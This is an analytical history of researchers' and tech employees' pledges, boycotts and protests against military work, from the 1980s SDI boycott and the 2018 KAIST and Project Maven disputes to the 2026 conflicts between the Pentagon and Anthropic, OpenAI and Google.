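The boycott did not leave SDI short of researchers. Academic scientists had sent its research office close to 2,000 applications by August 1985. In the first months of 1986 the office received 3,000 unsolicited proposals and had money for only a tenth of them, an SDI spokesman told the Los Angeles Times. Even if half of those applicants had joined the boycott, there would still have been 1,500 proposals for about 300 grants. Gronlund conceded that "there are lots of people still willing to work on it". Charles's *Low Profile for SDI Work on Campus* describes an electrical engineer at Cornell, one of the two universities where the campaign began, who was still growing semiconductor crystals with SDI money in 1988.

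The boycott may have lowered the quality of applicants, but the evidence is poor. Ionson said most signers worked in fields of no use to SDI, which would mean they had given up nothing. But he had originally been ordered to recruit the most brilliant minds in the country, and when many of them refused, he told people that two second-rate scientists were as good as one first-rate one. Nadis, who reports the remark, sympathised with the boycott, while the SDI office had a strong motive to deny any harm. Neither side compared the people who received grants with those who would have applied without the pledge.

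The scientists whose refusal would have hurt SDI most were in no position to sign the pledge. They worked at government and industrial laboratories, where they had little say over the source of their funding, and for some of them signing would have amounted to a promise to resign. Instead, more than 2,100 people from over 130 laboratories signed a letter asking Congress to limit SDI to exploratory research. Signing the pledge may have carried some risk for university scientists. Donald Hicks, who had been nominated to run the Pentagon's research, told a Senate committee that he was "not particularly interested" in funding people who spoke out against the department's aims.

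#### Funding

Congress did cut SDI's budget requests, providing $3.5 billion for 1987 against a request of $4.8 billion, according to Scribner in *The SDI 'Quick Fix' Is Fading Fast*. Physics Today's *SDI* gives the request as $5.35 billion, probably because it includes the Energy Department's share. Scribner expected a similar cut for 1988. The 1987 budget was still more than three times that of 1983. Congress slowed the programme, as Kogut had hoped, but did not stop it, and SDI lasted under that name until 1993, after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

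The boycott was one of several pressures on Congress. Scribner emphasises technical studies and congressional anger at the administration's reinterpretation of the 1972 treaty on missile defences. A report by two senators, based on interviews with more than 60 SDI researchers, concluded that an early system would destroy at most 16 percent of incoming Soviet warheads. The American Physical Society found that it would take at least ten more years of research to learn whether lasers and similar weapons could provide an effective defence. A congressional aide interviewed by Nadis could not say how much the boycott had contributed to the fall in support, but thought that "it all adds up".

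Lieutenant General James Abrahamson, SDI's director, gave perhaps the most telling evidence. In 1985 he dismissed his opponents as a few diehards, but a year later he said that their signature campaign was "having a lot of impact" and that he would have liked many of the signers on his side. He had little reason to exaggerate this loss of support.

*Discursive Choices*, by the historian Rebecca Slayton, treats the boycott as a social movement that crossed the line between science and politics. It argues that the boycott's members challenged military research at universities while forming identities that still fitted existing institutions. This conclusion concerns how scientists understood their role and leaves open how far the boycott affected budgets or recruitment. In a later talk, summarised in R&D World's *Who Speaks for Science?*, Slayton compared the dispute with the missile defence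 debate of the late 1960s. She said that computer experts' opponents in the 1960s had easily dismissed their objections as pessimism, but that the experts had gained standing by the 1980s. If she is right, the physicists and computer scientists who spoke against SDI drew partly on authority their fields had built up over the previous twenty years.

### The 2015 letter on autonomous weapons

AI researchers began by calling for a ban on AI weapons, in an open letter of July 2015 that did not commit its signers to refuse any work. The letter warned that if any major military power pushed ahead with such weapons, a global arms race would be almost inevitable, and that the weapons would become cheap and spread widely because they would need no rare materials. By 2020 the signers included 4,500 AI and robotics researchers, according to Belfield.

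Autonomous weapons were already on the international agenda before the open letters that supporters often credit with putting them there. Non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in early 2013. Late that year the states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty under which governments had already banned blinding lasers, agreed to discuss the subject. The letter came more than a year later and may have helped persuade states to set up a formal group of experts, which they agreed to do in December 2016. The letter from the founders of over a hundred AI and robotics companies, in August 2017, came too late to influence that decision.

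Belfield's claim covers more than any single letter. Members of the AI community worked inside the campaign from the start, spoke privately with diplomats and helped arms control organisations take up the issue. That work can explain the UN talks better than the signatures can, although it is harder to document.

### KAIST: a boycott settled in days

On 20 February 2018 KAIST, South Korea's leading research university, opened a centre for defence and AI with the arms company Hanwha Systems. Fortune (2018) cited local news reports that the centre would produce software for AI-based missiles, unmanned submarines and armed quadcopters by the end of the year. Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, organised a boycott by more than 50 researchers from 30 countries, including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell.

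The *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST* (2018) demanded only the president's assurance that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control. Until he gave it, the signers would not visit KAIST, host its staff or contribute to its research projects. They did not ask him to close the centre or end the partnership with Hanwha, though they pointed out that the company helped make cluster munitions, which many countries ban.

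The organisers had planned to publish the letter on 4 April. Times Higher Education's *Korean university ‘killer robots’ boycott called off* reports that KAIST, when asked about the letter, vehemently denied any intention of working on autonomous weapons. TRT World's *AI researchers end ban after S Korean university says no* reports that the university responded to the boycott within hours. Shin said that KAIST did not intend to develop "lethal autonomous weapons systems and killer robots", and The Engineer also quotes his promise to do no research on autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control", the phrase used in the letter. Walsh consulted the signers and called off the boycott on Monday 9 April.

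The letter probably caused KAIST's public assurance. The signers wrote that they had already asked for the same assurance and not received it, and KAIST gave it as soon as the threat became public. Few other cases allow such a direct comparison between a private request and a public one.

It is much less clear whether the assurance changed any research. KAIST maintained that it had never planned to build such weapons. NDTV reported that the centre would still do military research on command and control, navigation for large unmanned undersea vehicles, aircraft training, and object tracking and recognition. The promise ruled out building autonomous weapons but not developing components, such as navigation and tracking, that an engineer could use in them. The boycott ended without any inspection. Hanwha made no promise and could pursue the same work elsewhere.

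### The Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge

Three months later, at an AI conference in Stockholm on 18 July 2018, the Future of Life Institute announced a pledge by AI researchers on autonomous weapons. DSIAC's *Elon Musk, Google DeepMind Founders, and Others Sign Pledge* (2018), published by an information centre of the US Defense Department, noted that earlier letters had asked the United Nations to act, whereas this was the first time that the people involved had individually promised not to develop the technology.

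The signers pledged to "neither participate in nor support" any work on lethal autonomous weapons, from designing and building them to selling them or using them in war. They said they were holding themselves to this standard because there were no international rules. At launch, over 160 companies and organisations from 36 countries and 2,400 individuals from 90 countries had signed, including Google DeepMind, its co-founder Demis Hassabis, University College London, Elon Musk, Bengio, Russell and Walsh. By August 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported 5,218 signatures.

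The autonomous weapons pledge includes no monitoring or penalties. It does not ask signers to report on their work or say who decides whether a project is covered. The physicists' pledge had no enforcement either, but it was easier to check because the only question was whether a scientist had taken money from one funder, SDI. Compliance with the weapons pledge depends on what a system does and how an army uses it. A researcher who improves object recognition for self-driving cars may never learn that a drone maker has used the method, and "support" could be read very broadly or very narrowly.

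The definition also leaves a gap because it covers only weapons that act without human intervention. In Ukraine, many drones now steer themselves through the last stretch of an attack after a pilot has chosen the target. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, warn that having a human "in the loop" increasingly means that someone presses a button with little insight into what the system is doing or why. A company could supply such a system and still claim to have kept the pledge, because a human remains involved.

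### Weapons, talks and signers since 2018

Armies and manufacturers went ahead with autonomous weapons. Until about 2015, the main operational weapon that could hunt for its own targets was Israel's Harpy, which circles an area and crashes into radars. By 2024, Simmons-Edler and colleagues counted at least 24 models of such loitering munitions in 16 countries. Turkey's Kargu-2, which its maker equipped to recognise and attack individual people, had reached the battlefield in Libya. The specifications of at least 14 other models suggested that they could follow or attack a person without an operator. Governments and manufacturers are often vague about whether soldiers have used the autonomous modes, so it is unclear how many attacks took place without a human decision.

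The authors conclude that it seems increasingly too late to discuss a complete ban. They want governments to disclose how autonomous their weapons are, and universities and companies to state publicly how much military work they accept. The second proposal would at least have made the 2018 pledge easier to check.

The UN group of experts met for years without producing a treaty. It works by consensus, so one state can block an agreement. In 2023 the Secretary-General called for a binding treaty by 2026, and the group received a mandate to draft elements of an instrument for a review conference due in November 2026. No state has a veto in the General Assembly, where 166 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2024 and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea opposed it. But the Assembly cannot bind its members, and by September 2026 treaty negotiations had not begun.

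Nobody has published a systematic account of what the pledge's signers have done since. Google DeepMind, the most prominent organisation among them, shows how hard it would be to judge their conduct. It signed in July 2018, only weeks after Google excluded AI weapons from its business. In February 2025 Google removed that exclusion from its principles, and Hassabis co-wrote the announcement. This did not breach the pledge, which covers only lethal autonomous weapons and leaves companies free to do much other military work. But outsiders can no longer point to a company policy that rules out such weapons, and they cannot check whether the pledge does so in practice.

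### Agenda-setter or empty promise

The pledge more plausibly helped to stigmatise autonomous weapons, one of its stated aims, than set the agenda for a ban. It gave campaigners a list of well-known scientists and companies that had refused any involvement with the weapons, and it gave young engineers a respectable reason to refuse. Support for a ban has grown from 22 states in the spring of 2018, as counted by the organisers of the KAIST boycott, to the 30 now listed on the pledge's web page. But the campaign was already gaining states before the pledge existed, and according to the page, the governments took their position independently of it. China, the largest military power on the list, has said that it wants to ban the use of such weapons but not their development.

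The opposing claim, that the pledge bound only people who would have abstained anyway, fits most academics and Google DeepMind, which already had a company policy. No leading arms maker was among the named signers at launch. The claim does not fit ClearPath Robotics, which gave up possible customers.

Signers' circumstances also change. A student could sign in 2018 without giving anything up, but keeping the promise in 2026 may mean turning down a well-paid job, because far more companies now work for armed forces. Google's change of policy has the same effect on its employees who signed, since the pledge is now stricter than the company's principles. So the pledge may bind more people today than at launch. But signing was never a strong signal of conviction, because the sacrifice came later, and a signer who quietly changes employer or project faces no visible penalty for breaking the pledge.

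Even if every signatory had kept the pledge, those who wanted autonomous weapons could still have obtained them. Simmons-Edler and colleagues report that Russia's Lancet munition tracks targets with a commercial computing module made by Nvidia. An army that can buy such hardware and adapt published methods does not need any particular researcher, or even most of the 5,218 signatories.

### Why KAIST yielded and states did not

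KAIST was vulnerable to the threat because a research university needs visitors, joint projects and the good opinion of its field. Some of the field's best-known scientists proposed to withhold all three, and KAIST could hardly have replaced people like Hinton and Bengio. The signers could easily carry out their threat, and Shin could end it by issuing a statement, without closing the centre, ending the partnership or giving up four areas of military research.

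States had none of these reasons to give way. Researchers cannot boycott a government as they can a university, because armies buy their weapons from companies, and most of those companies' engineers signed no pledge. A government that renounced autonomous weapons would also have to trust its rivals to do the same, and inspectors would struggle to tell a remotely piloted drone from an autonomous one because the difference may be only a software update. Under a consensus rule, the states most reluctant to give up the weapons can block an agreement.

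The NIH wanted guidelines for recombinant DNA research and could impose them through its grants, so the biologists' restraint soon became a rule. SDI had the president's support and ten proposals for every grant it could fund, so the physicists' refusal hurt its reputation more than its research. For AI researchers hoping to repeat the success of 1974, the closest equivalent of the NIH would be a public funder, large company or supplier of computing power that could attach conditions to something developers need. Defence ministries are a poor substitute because they buy the weapons.

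### Limits of the comparison

That explanation came after the outcomes were known, and the cases differ in too many ways to test it. The biologists postponed a few experiments, the physicists refused money from one funder, the KAIST signers withheld cooperation from one university, and the 2018 signers permanently renounced a class of weapons. The four groups also faced different opponents in different decades. With so few cases, an explanation based on how much there was to lose by yielding would fit as well as one based on the power of funders, and we can't observe what would have happened to SDI without a boycott.

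The lesson can also depend on which precedents are chosen. Nadis cites 18 West German scientists who refused in 1957 to work on atomic weapons, and says their protest "completely killed" a government project. But West Germany had already renounced making such weapons in 1954, so the protest had much less left to achieve. He also describes a pledge against research on biological and chemical weapons, inspired by the SDI boycott, that gathered several hundred signatures in its first two months in 1987. Few people now mention this pledge, but a list of precedents that includes Asilomar and omits it will make refusal look more effective than it usually is.

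A technology's past also does not determine how easily people can withhold it now. In 1974 a dangerous recombinant DNA experiment needed a laboratory, trained staff and usually a grant. Anyone with a computer can copy published AI software, although training the largest models still takes money and specialised chips that only a few organisations have. Refusing to work might therefore be more effective against the largest models than it has been against small drones, but none of the pledges of 1974, 1985 or 2018 tested that.

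How well a pledge seems to have worked also depends on when it is judged. The biologists' precautions looked prudent in 1975, but by 1979 many of the scientists who had asked for them thought them excessive. In 1988 the physicists could point to two years of budget cuts, but SDI continued for another five years. The KAIST boycott was judged after five days, on the word of the university's president. A sounder judgement would need a record of what the centre has built since 2018.

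## Google and Project Maven, 2018

Unlike the KAIST boycott, which came from outside the university and ended within days, the protest against Project Maven came from Google's own employees, who opposed a contract the company had already signed. Outsiders can follow the protest unusually closely through managers' leaked emails, and can see what became of Google's concessions in the eight years since.

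### The contract

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than its analysts could watch. Conger and Cameron's *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones* made Google's part public on 6 March 2018. The software's first task was to find vehicles and other objects in the footage, in as many as 38 categories, and it also let analysts track people as they entered and left different places. It flagged images for human review and did not control weapons. But some drones rely on this kind of analysis to identify human targets for missiles, according to Bend Bulletin's *Google will not renew Pentagon contract for AI* (2018), so the software could contribute to a strike. The military was already using Maven's tools against the Islamic State by December 2017, according to *Project Maven brings AI to the fight against ISIS* (2017), published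 by CNAS, a Washington defence think tank.

Google won its share of the work in September 2017 as a subcontractor to ECS Federal, under terms that barred press releases unless both sides agreed. Its managers' emails from that month appear in The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018). Aileen Black, of the defence sales team, told colleagues that the deal was worth $25 million to $30 million, of which Google would receive $15 million over 18 months. She added that spending was budgeted at $250 million a year as the programme grew. The Intercept took this as Google's expected revenue, but she may have meant the Pentagon's total spending on Maven.

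Either sum was small for a company with revenue of $110 billion in 2017, as even $250 million a year would have added only about 0.2 percent. Black valued the contract partly for the business that might follow. She linked it to the Pentagon's plan to move its computing to the cloud, apparently meaning the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) contract, worth up to $10 billion over ten years. The Pentagon was also speeding up Google's security certification, which she called "priceless".

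Managers recognized the risk of bad publicity before any employee had signed a protest letter. Fei-Fei Li, head scientist at Google Cloud, wrote that the deal would be "red meat to the media" and urged colleagues to protect the company's positive image. Black expected the news to come out eventually and suggested that Google announce it on its own terms, but the company never did.

### From complaint to revolt

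One of the protest's organisers, using the pseudonym Kim, told Tarnoff, a co-founder of Logic Magazine, that objections began almost as soon as Google had signed. Employees from several parts of the company took their concerns to Diane Greene, the head of Google Cloud, and to the human resources and ethics compliance teams, which dismissed them. The group then described the project on Google's internal social network. Most employees outside the cloud unit first heard of Maven in February 2018, five months after Google had signed, according to Bloomberg's *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018).

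According to Bloomberg, nine engineers in Google's cloud division refused early in 2018 to build an "air gap", a feature that physically separates a customer's computers from others on a network and that would have helped Google win sensitive military contracts. One of Bloomberg's sources said that Urs Hölzle, Google's top technical executive, postponed the feature, while another said the engineers only reduced its scope. Current and former employees called the refusal a catalyst for the larger protest. But the feature was not technically very difficult, and Google could easily have found other people to build it.

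Kim recalled that the letter to Pichai collected about a hundred signatures on its first night and had a thousand within a day. At a company meeting the next day, a woman who had left the Defense Department to avoid such work asked how else she could object. Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders, replied that being able to ask the question was her voice. Five or six hundred more people signed that day and another thousand the day after. Kim thought Brin's answer had helped the campaign, though signatures were already rising fast.

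The signers made a business case as well as a moral one. They warned that Project Maven would hurt Google's brand and hiring, which might persuade even executives who had no moral objection to drone strikes. They also addressed the argument that Microsoft and Amazon were taking part. In the text published by Global News, they wrote that Google's history, its "don't be evil" motto and its reach into billions of lives set it apart, and that it could not hand moral responsibility for its technology to third parties.

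*Inside Google's Civil War* (Kowitt, 2019) reports that the letter eventually had nearly 5,000 signatures. According to Bloomberg, 4,000 signatories were roughly 5 percent of Google's full-time staff.

#### Management's defence

Google first defended the work as limited. A spokesman quoted in eWeek's *Google Employees Asking Company to Withdraw From Pentagon AI Project* (2018) said that it was "non-offensive" and used only unclassified data and open-source software available to any cloud customer. Greene told staff that the contract was worth only $9 million. By 13 April, according to Fortune (2018), managers were also promising new ethical principles, and they held three two-hour meetings on Maven, one each for the American, European and Asian offices.

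Further details weakened the defence. According to Kim, the news site Defense One reported on 12 April that Pentagon officials regarded Maven as a pilot for further work with Google, including JEDI. Kim accused the leadership of lying. In an internal note on 8 June, Greene admitted that her $9 million figure had been wrong and said she had not always had accurate information. She wrote that she had delayed correcting the figure for fear that the correction would leak and start another round of press coverage. Her explanation does not establish whether she knew the right figure when she gave the wrong one.

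#### The resignations

Gizmodo (2018) broke the news of the dozen or so resignations on 14 May, calling them the first known mass resignations at Google over one of its business decisions. According to Gray's *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract* (2018), the employees complained about the ethics of drone warfare, secrecy, and managers who no longer listened. Privacy International's *Google employees resign to protest work for US military* reports that some also objected to Google's sponsorship of the Conservative Political Action Conference and had concerns about diversity. One departing employee said they could no longer in good faith recommend that anyone join the company (Common Dreams, *A Dozen Google Employees Resign Over Pentagon Drone Contract*, 2018).

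In mid-May Google was still defending the project, and Gizmodo wrote that pressure from employees had apparently done little to change the company's position. At a meeting on 1 June, Greene told cloud staff that Google would not renew the contract when it ended in March 2019. Kim was surprised, because some organisers had grown discouraged.

### Why Google gave way

Greene told staff at that meeting that Google would not choose to pursue Maven today because the backlash had been terrible for the company, and that it had decided to pursue the project when it was seeking military work more aggressively. This comes from Gizmodo's account, which Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018) reproduces. Three people at the meeting described it to Gizmodo, and Greene was speaking to her own staff, so her explanation deserves more weight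 than a press statement would. But "backlash" could cover the petition, the resignations and the news coverage.

The petition alone explains little of Google's decision not to renew the Maven contract. Thousands of employees had signed by early April, but for the next two months Google offered only meetings and a promise to write AI principles. Pichai later played the protest down, though he had an obvious reason not to encourage another petition. According to Kowitt, he told a New York Times conference, "We don't run the company by referendum," and said he had listened to the people actually working on AI.

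However, his remark supports the idea that specialists had more influence than other staff. Bend Bulletin reported that many of Google's top AI researchers feared that Maven was a first step towards lethal uses of AI. It is harder to show that this influence came from their threat to leave. About one in 330 signers resigned, and the best-known were not AI researchers. Tyler Breisacher developed software for Google's infrastructure, and Laura Nolan was an engineer in Ireland who said her work would have enabled later stages of Maven. Nobody has published a count of AI researchers who threatened to leave. The resignations may have mattered more because of the news coverage than because Google lost skilled staff.

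The press coverage fits the timing best. The Intercept published the leaked emails on 31 May, one day before Greene's announcement, and readers could compare the $9 million she had mentioned with the $250 million a year in Black's email. But managers had probably begun to change course before then. They had been working on the principles since April, and in the week the emails were published, Google told The New York Times that the principles would rule out AI in weapons. The influence of the press also can't be separated from that of the employees, who supplied many of the stories.

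Academics added to the bad publicity with a letter supporting the employees. It had more than 90 signatures in mid-May, according to Digital Trends' *Google reportedly plans to end involvement with Project Maven*, and over 700 by the time Google gave way, according to The Intercept (2018). One signer, Terry Winograd, had supervised Google co-founder Larry Page at Stanford. Kim believed the letter put great pressure on Li, who was also a Stanford professor, but Li has not confirmed this in any of these accounts.

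Fear for the brand is the best-supported motive, because it appears in Li's email before the protest and in Greene's explanation afterwards. In the illustrative model of a company's choice, the damage to reputation probably weighed more than the cost of replacing the people who left. Fear for recruitment is plausible but less well documented. The signers predicted harm to hiring, and at least one departing employee stopped recommending the company, but managers do not discuss this harm in any of the leaked emails.

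Bend Bulletin reported that business-minded officials at Google worried that the protests would hurt its chances of winning more work from the Defense Department. Google may therefore have dropped the $15 million contract to protect larger ones. If so, the employees still caused the decision, but managers made it to preserve the military business that the signers wanted to end.

### The AI Principles and the JEDI withdrawal

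Google met neither of the letter's demands in full. The signers had asked it to cancel Maven immediately, but it kept working on the project until March 2019. Kim wanted the company to cancel at once and admit a mistake. The signers had also asked for a ban on all warfare technology. The AI Principles of 7 June excluded weapons but still allowed sales to the military.

The principles listed four kinds of application that Google would not pursue: weapons, technologies likely to cause overall harm, surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms, and anything whose purpose went against widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Google also set up internal reviews, including a Responsible Innovation team, to judge uses of its AI. The company wrote and interpreted the rules itself, so employees had no independent body to appeal to.

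On 8 October 2018 Google said that it would not bid for JEDI because it could not be sure that the work would fit its AI Principles, and because parts of the contract were beyond its government certifications. Fox Business' *Google pulls out of race for billion dollar Pentagon defense contract* quotes both reasons in full. Firstpost explains that Google held a "moderate" security rating, while Amazon and Microsoft had higher clearance.

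The Tech Workers Coalition, an advocacy group, credited sustained pressure from workers, according to AI Business (2018), which found it unclear how much the missing certifications had mattered. The certifications may have been enough on their own to keep Google out. But Google also lacked the air gap that the nine engineers had declined to build, and Bloomberg had warned in June that the company might struggle to win parts of JEDI without it. If Google delayed the air gap because of the engineers, their refusal contributed to the technical reason as well.

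When Google withdrew from the competition for JEDI, it said it would have bid for portions of the contract if the Pentagon had allowed several suppliers, according to a statement quoted in Android Central's *Google withdraws its bid for Pentagon's $10 billion cloud contract*. Days earlier, Pichai had secretly visited the Pentagon to improve relations, Data Center Dynamics reported. Black told a trade publication that Google was "heavily pursuing" Pentagon contracts open to more than one cloud company, according to Edwards (2018).

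### How long the gains lasted

Google kept to its decision not to renew the Maven contract, but it remained indirectly connected to the project. In late February 2019 Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, told staff by email that another technology company would take over the work. The Intercept (2019), which obtained the email, reported that the unnamed company would use Google's ordinary cloud computing service for some of the work, but not its AI services. Google's ethics review had approved the new supplier. Walker said Google was still exploring military work in areas such as cybersecurity, training and health care.

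By March 2019 a defence start-up, Anduril Industries, was linked to Maven, according to The Intercept (2019). That summer Google employees complained about Gradient Ventures, a Google investment fund that had backed a start-up helping the Army analyse battlefield drone data. They told The Intercept (2019) that such investments seemed to get around Google's commitment to vet and disclose military uses of AI. The principles covered what Google itself did with AI, but the company could still profit from what others did.

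The weapons exclusion lasted six years and eight months, until Google dropped it in February 2025 along with the rest of its list of exclusions. In an announcement co-written by Hassabis, Google cited global competition for AI leadership in a more complex geopolitical landscape, according to the newsletter Memorandum. By December 2025 Google had become the first AI supplier on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform, and in April 2026 it agreed to let the military use its models on classified networks.

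Beatrice Nolan (2026) reports in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that the change alarmed critics. The 2018 protesters had already answered a version of Google's argument. They wrote in their letter that other companies' participation did not make Maven any less risky for Google, and Kim said that a refusal at one company encourages workers at others to refuse too.

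Competition over military AI also existed in 2018, when the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon, compared it to the race for nuclear weapons in the 1940s. Google adopted the exclusion anyway. By 2025 AI was far more capable and the possible contracts were more valuable, so the same promise would have cost Google more.

### Did the protest only move the work?

The Pentagon had little trouble doing without Google. Amazon and other large companies had competed for the contract, and Amazon's cloud was already handling some Maven work, according to Black's emails. In April 2018, during the protest, the Pentagon gave the project another $100 million. Maven also appears to have worked without Google's contribution from the start. Its tools reached the battlefield in December 2017, but according to Google's internal timeline, Air Force analysts would start testing the company's product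 only in June 2018. The protest may not have changed the number of drone images that software sorted.

Defenders of the protest can reply that it delayed and hindered cooperation between the Pentagon and one of the world's leading AI companies. Beatrice Nolan writes that the backlash made Google wary of any defence work. For more than six years, an executive who wanted a weapons contract would have had to break or rewrite a published rule, and the company gave up at least a chance at the JEDI contract. The dispute also hurt Google internally. In its annual staff survey for 2018, 74 percent of respondents had confidence in Pichai and his management team, down 18 percentage points from the year before. But 2018 was also the year of a secret project to build a censored search engine for China and a walkout by 20,000 employees over sexual harassment, so Maven can account for only part of the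 fall.

The case that the protest caused delay is therefore stronger for Google than for the Pentagon. Google's absence might have deprived the military of better tools, since its AI researchers were among the best in the field, but none of these reports documents a delay to Maven or a higher cost. JEDI is poor evidence of delay, because Google might have been ineligible or lost to Amazon or Microsoft anyway. Kim's claim that a refusal at one company spreads to others would, if true, be the most important answer to the objection. It can be tested against what employees at other companies later achieved.

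Google also made the next protest harder to organise. Laura Nolan, one of the engineers who resigned, told Beatrice Nolan that the company had learned from Maven to restrict internal communication and had shut down many of its mailing lists and its internal social network. The organisers had used that network to tell their colleagues about the contract.

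## Employee protests against classified military contracts at Google and OpenAI

In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. More than 600 employees had asked Sundar Pichai to refuse such work, much as employees had in 2018 over Project Maven, but this time the company went ahead. Two months earlier, the government had begun punishing a competitor for rejecting the same terms.

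### Anthropic's refusal and its price

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had already loosened its terms for national security customers. It still barred "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of a later court opinion. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to add a clause to its AI contracts allowing it to use models for any lawful purpose. On 24 February he gave Dario Amodei three days to accept, and Amodei refused on the 26th.

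The next day Hegseth publicly ordered the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government normally reserves that label for firms tied to foreign adversaries. The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, barred other contractors from subcontracting to it, and on 6 March ordered its own offices to remove Claude within 180 days.

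Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two different statutes, and the courts have reached opposite results. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company provisionally on 26 March (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, 2026) and issued a final ruling in its favour on 27 August. She found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising the government. Under her order, the Pentagon may stop buying Claude but may not cut the company off from unrelated business (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026).

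In Washington, a federal appeals court declined on 8 April to suspend the designation made under the other statute, and on 25 September it ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. According to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority held that a reasonable fear that Claude might fail during an operation was enough, even without a hostile motive. It pointed to one agency where Claude had declined to help researchers, and to a possible military operation that Anthropic had described as a breach of its terms. The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent. The majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports.

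On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). By 20 November the court had not decided, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The designation still stands. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk because its terms rule out things the department needs, such as weapons development (Freedom Bunker, 2026, *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk*).

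Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, but Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026) notes that no court has confirmed the figure. The company nevertheless listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November, and they closed that day above the offer price. Refusing the Pentagon was expensive for Anthropic but did not ruin it, which Google's managers could not have known in April.

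### OpenAI's contract and partial retreat

In the days around Anthropic's deadline, employees of Google and OpenAI signed a joint open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging both companies to hold to the same two limits as Anthropic. Without a common position, the Pentagon could win over each company by suggesting that the other was about to give in.

OpenAI announced its own contract on 27 February, the day the deadline expired. The company had publicly supported Anthropic's limits and said that its contract protected them, but some analysts found wide loopholes in its wording. Employees objected, customers boycotted ChatGPT, and at least one senior employee resigned. According to Beatrice Nolan, the backlash was so widespread that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said the company would renegotiate parts of it.

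In July OpenAI stated that its Pentagon contracts did not allow mass domestic surveillance, the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, or high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This is the company's own summary, and "direct" arguably does not cover software that suggests targets to an officer who then launches the weapon. The Intercept reported in September that the Pentagon had asked OpenAI for AI designed to rarely refuse requests.

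Customers probably did more than staff to bring about OpenAI's retreat, though their influence is hard to separate because employees, customers and journalists were all complaining at once. In the roughly comparable case of Google, staff also organised against a Pentagon contract, but there was no similar customer boycott, and the company changed nothing. A ChatGPT user could switch in minutes to Claude, whose maker had just refused the Pentagon. Leaving Gemini takes more effort, because many people use it as part of Google's search engine, email and phones. Altman's apology also concerned how the deal looked, which matters most to people outside the company.

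This conclusion is tentative because the two companies also differed in other ways. OpenAI had endorsed Anthropic's limits just before signing, so it could be accused of hypocrisy, while Google had dropped its exclusion of AI weapons a year earlier. When OpenAI signed, the Pentagon was losing Claude and had reason to keep a new supplier happy, but by late April it had several suppliers. Staff may also have influenced customers, because a senior resignation attracts press coverage.

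Whoever deserves the credit, OpenAI gave up little. It promised better wording and kept the contract.

### The letters at Google

By late February, journalists were reporting that Google was close to a similar agreement. Alex Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, describes the employee opposition in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026). On 26 February he posted a message in an internal discussion channel urging Google to stand with Anthropic, and more than 125 colleagues reacted with a heart. He understood that Google discouraged organising in its large channels, so he noted who had responded and contacted them privately. Within a day or two, about 250 employees of Google DeepMind and Google Research had signed a petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a leader of the Gemini project.

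On 9 March, Dean signed an amicus brief (a document in which outsiders advise a court) supporting Anthropic. Eighteen people from Google DeepMind signed it, including eight whom Turner had recruited. Google itself did not file a brief, although Microsoft did.

The brief seems to have worried the Pentagon more than Google. The New York Times reported on 18 March, in a passage that Turner quotes, that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven in 2018. A former official said the employees' signatures had added to fears that Google might back out again. Turner believes his recruiting helped cause this hesitation. If so, the protest delayed Google's deal by at most a few weeks, since the company signed about six weeks later.

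The last and largest letter came on 27 April, when more than 600 employees asked Pichai to refuse classified AI work. Turner signed it, although he thought a ban on all classified contracts was the wrong line to draw. News of the deal broke the same day. Google did not announce it internally, and Turner learned of it at 11:45 p.m. through a Signal group. The letter later reached around 1,000 signatures, a Google DeepMind researcher told Beatrice Nolan, but by then Google had signed the deal. Managers responded with a memo saying that the company "proudly" worked with the US military.

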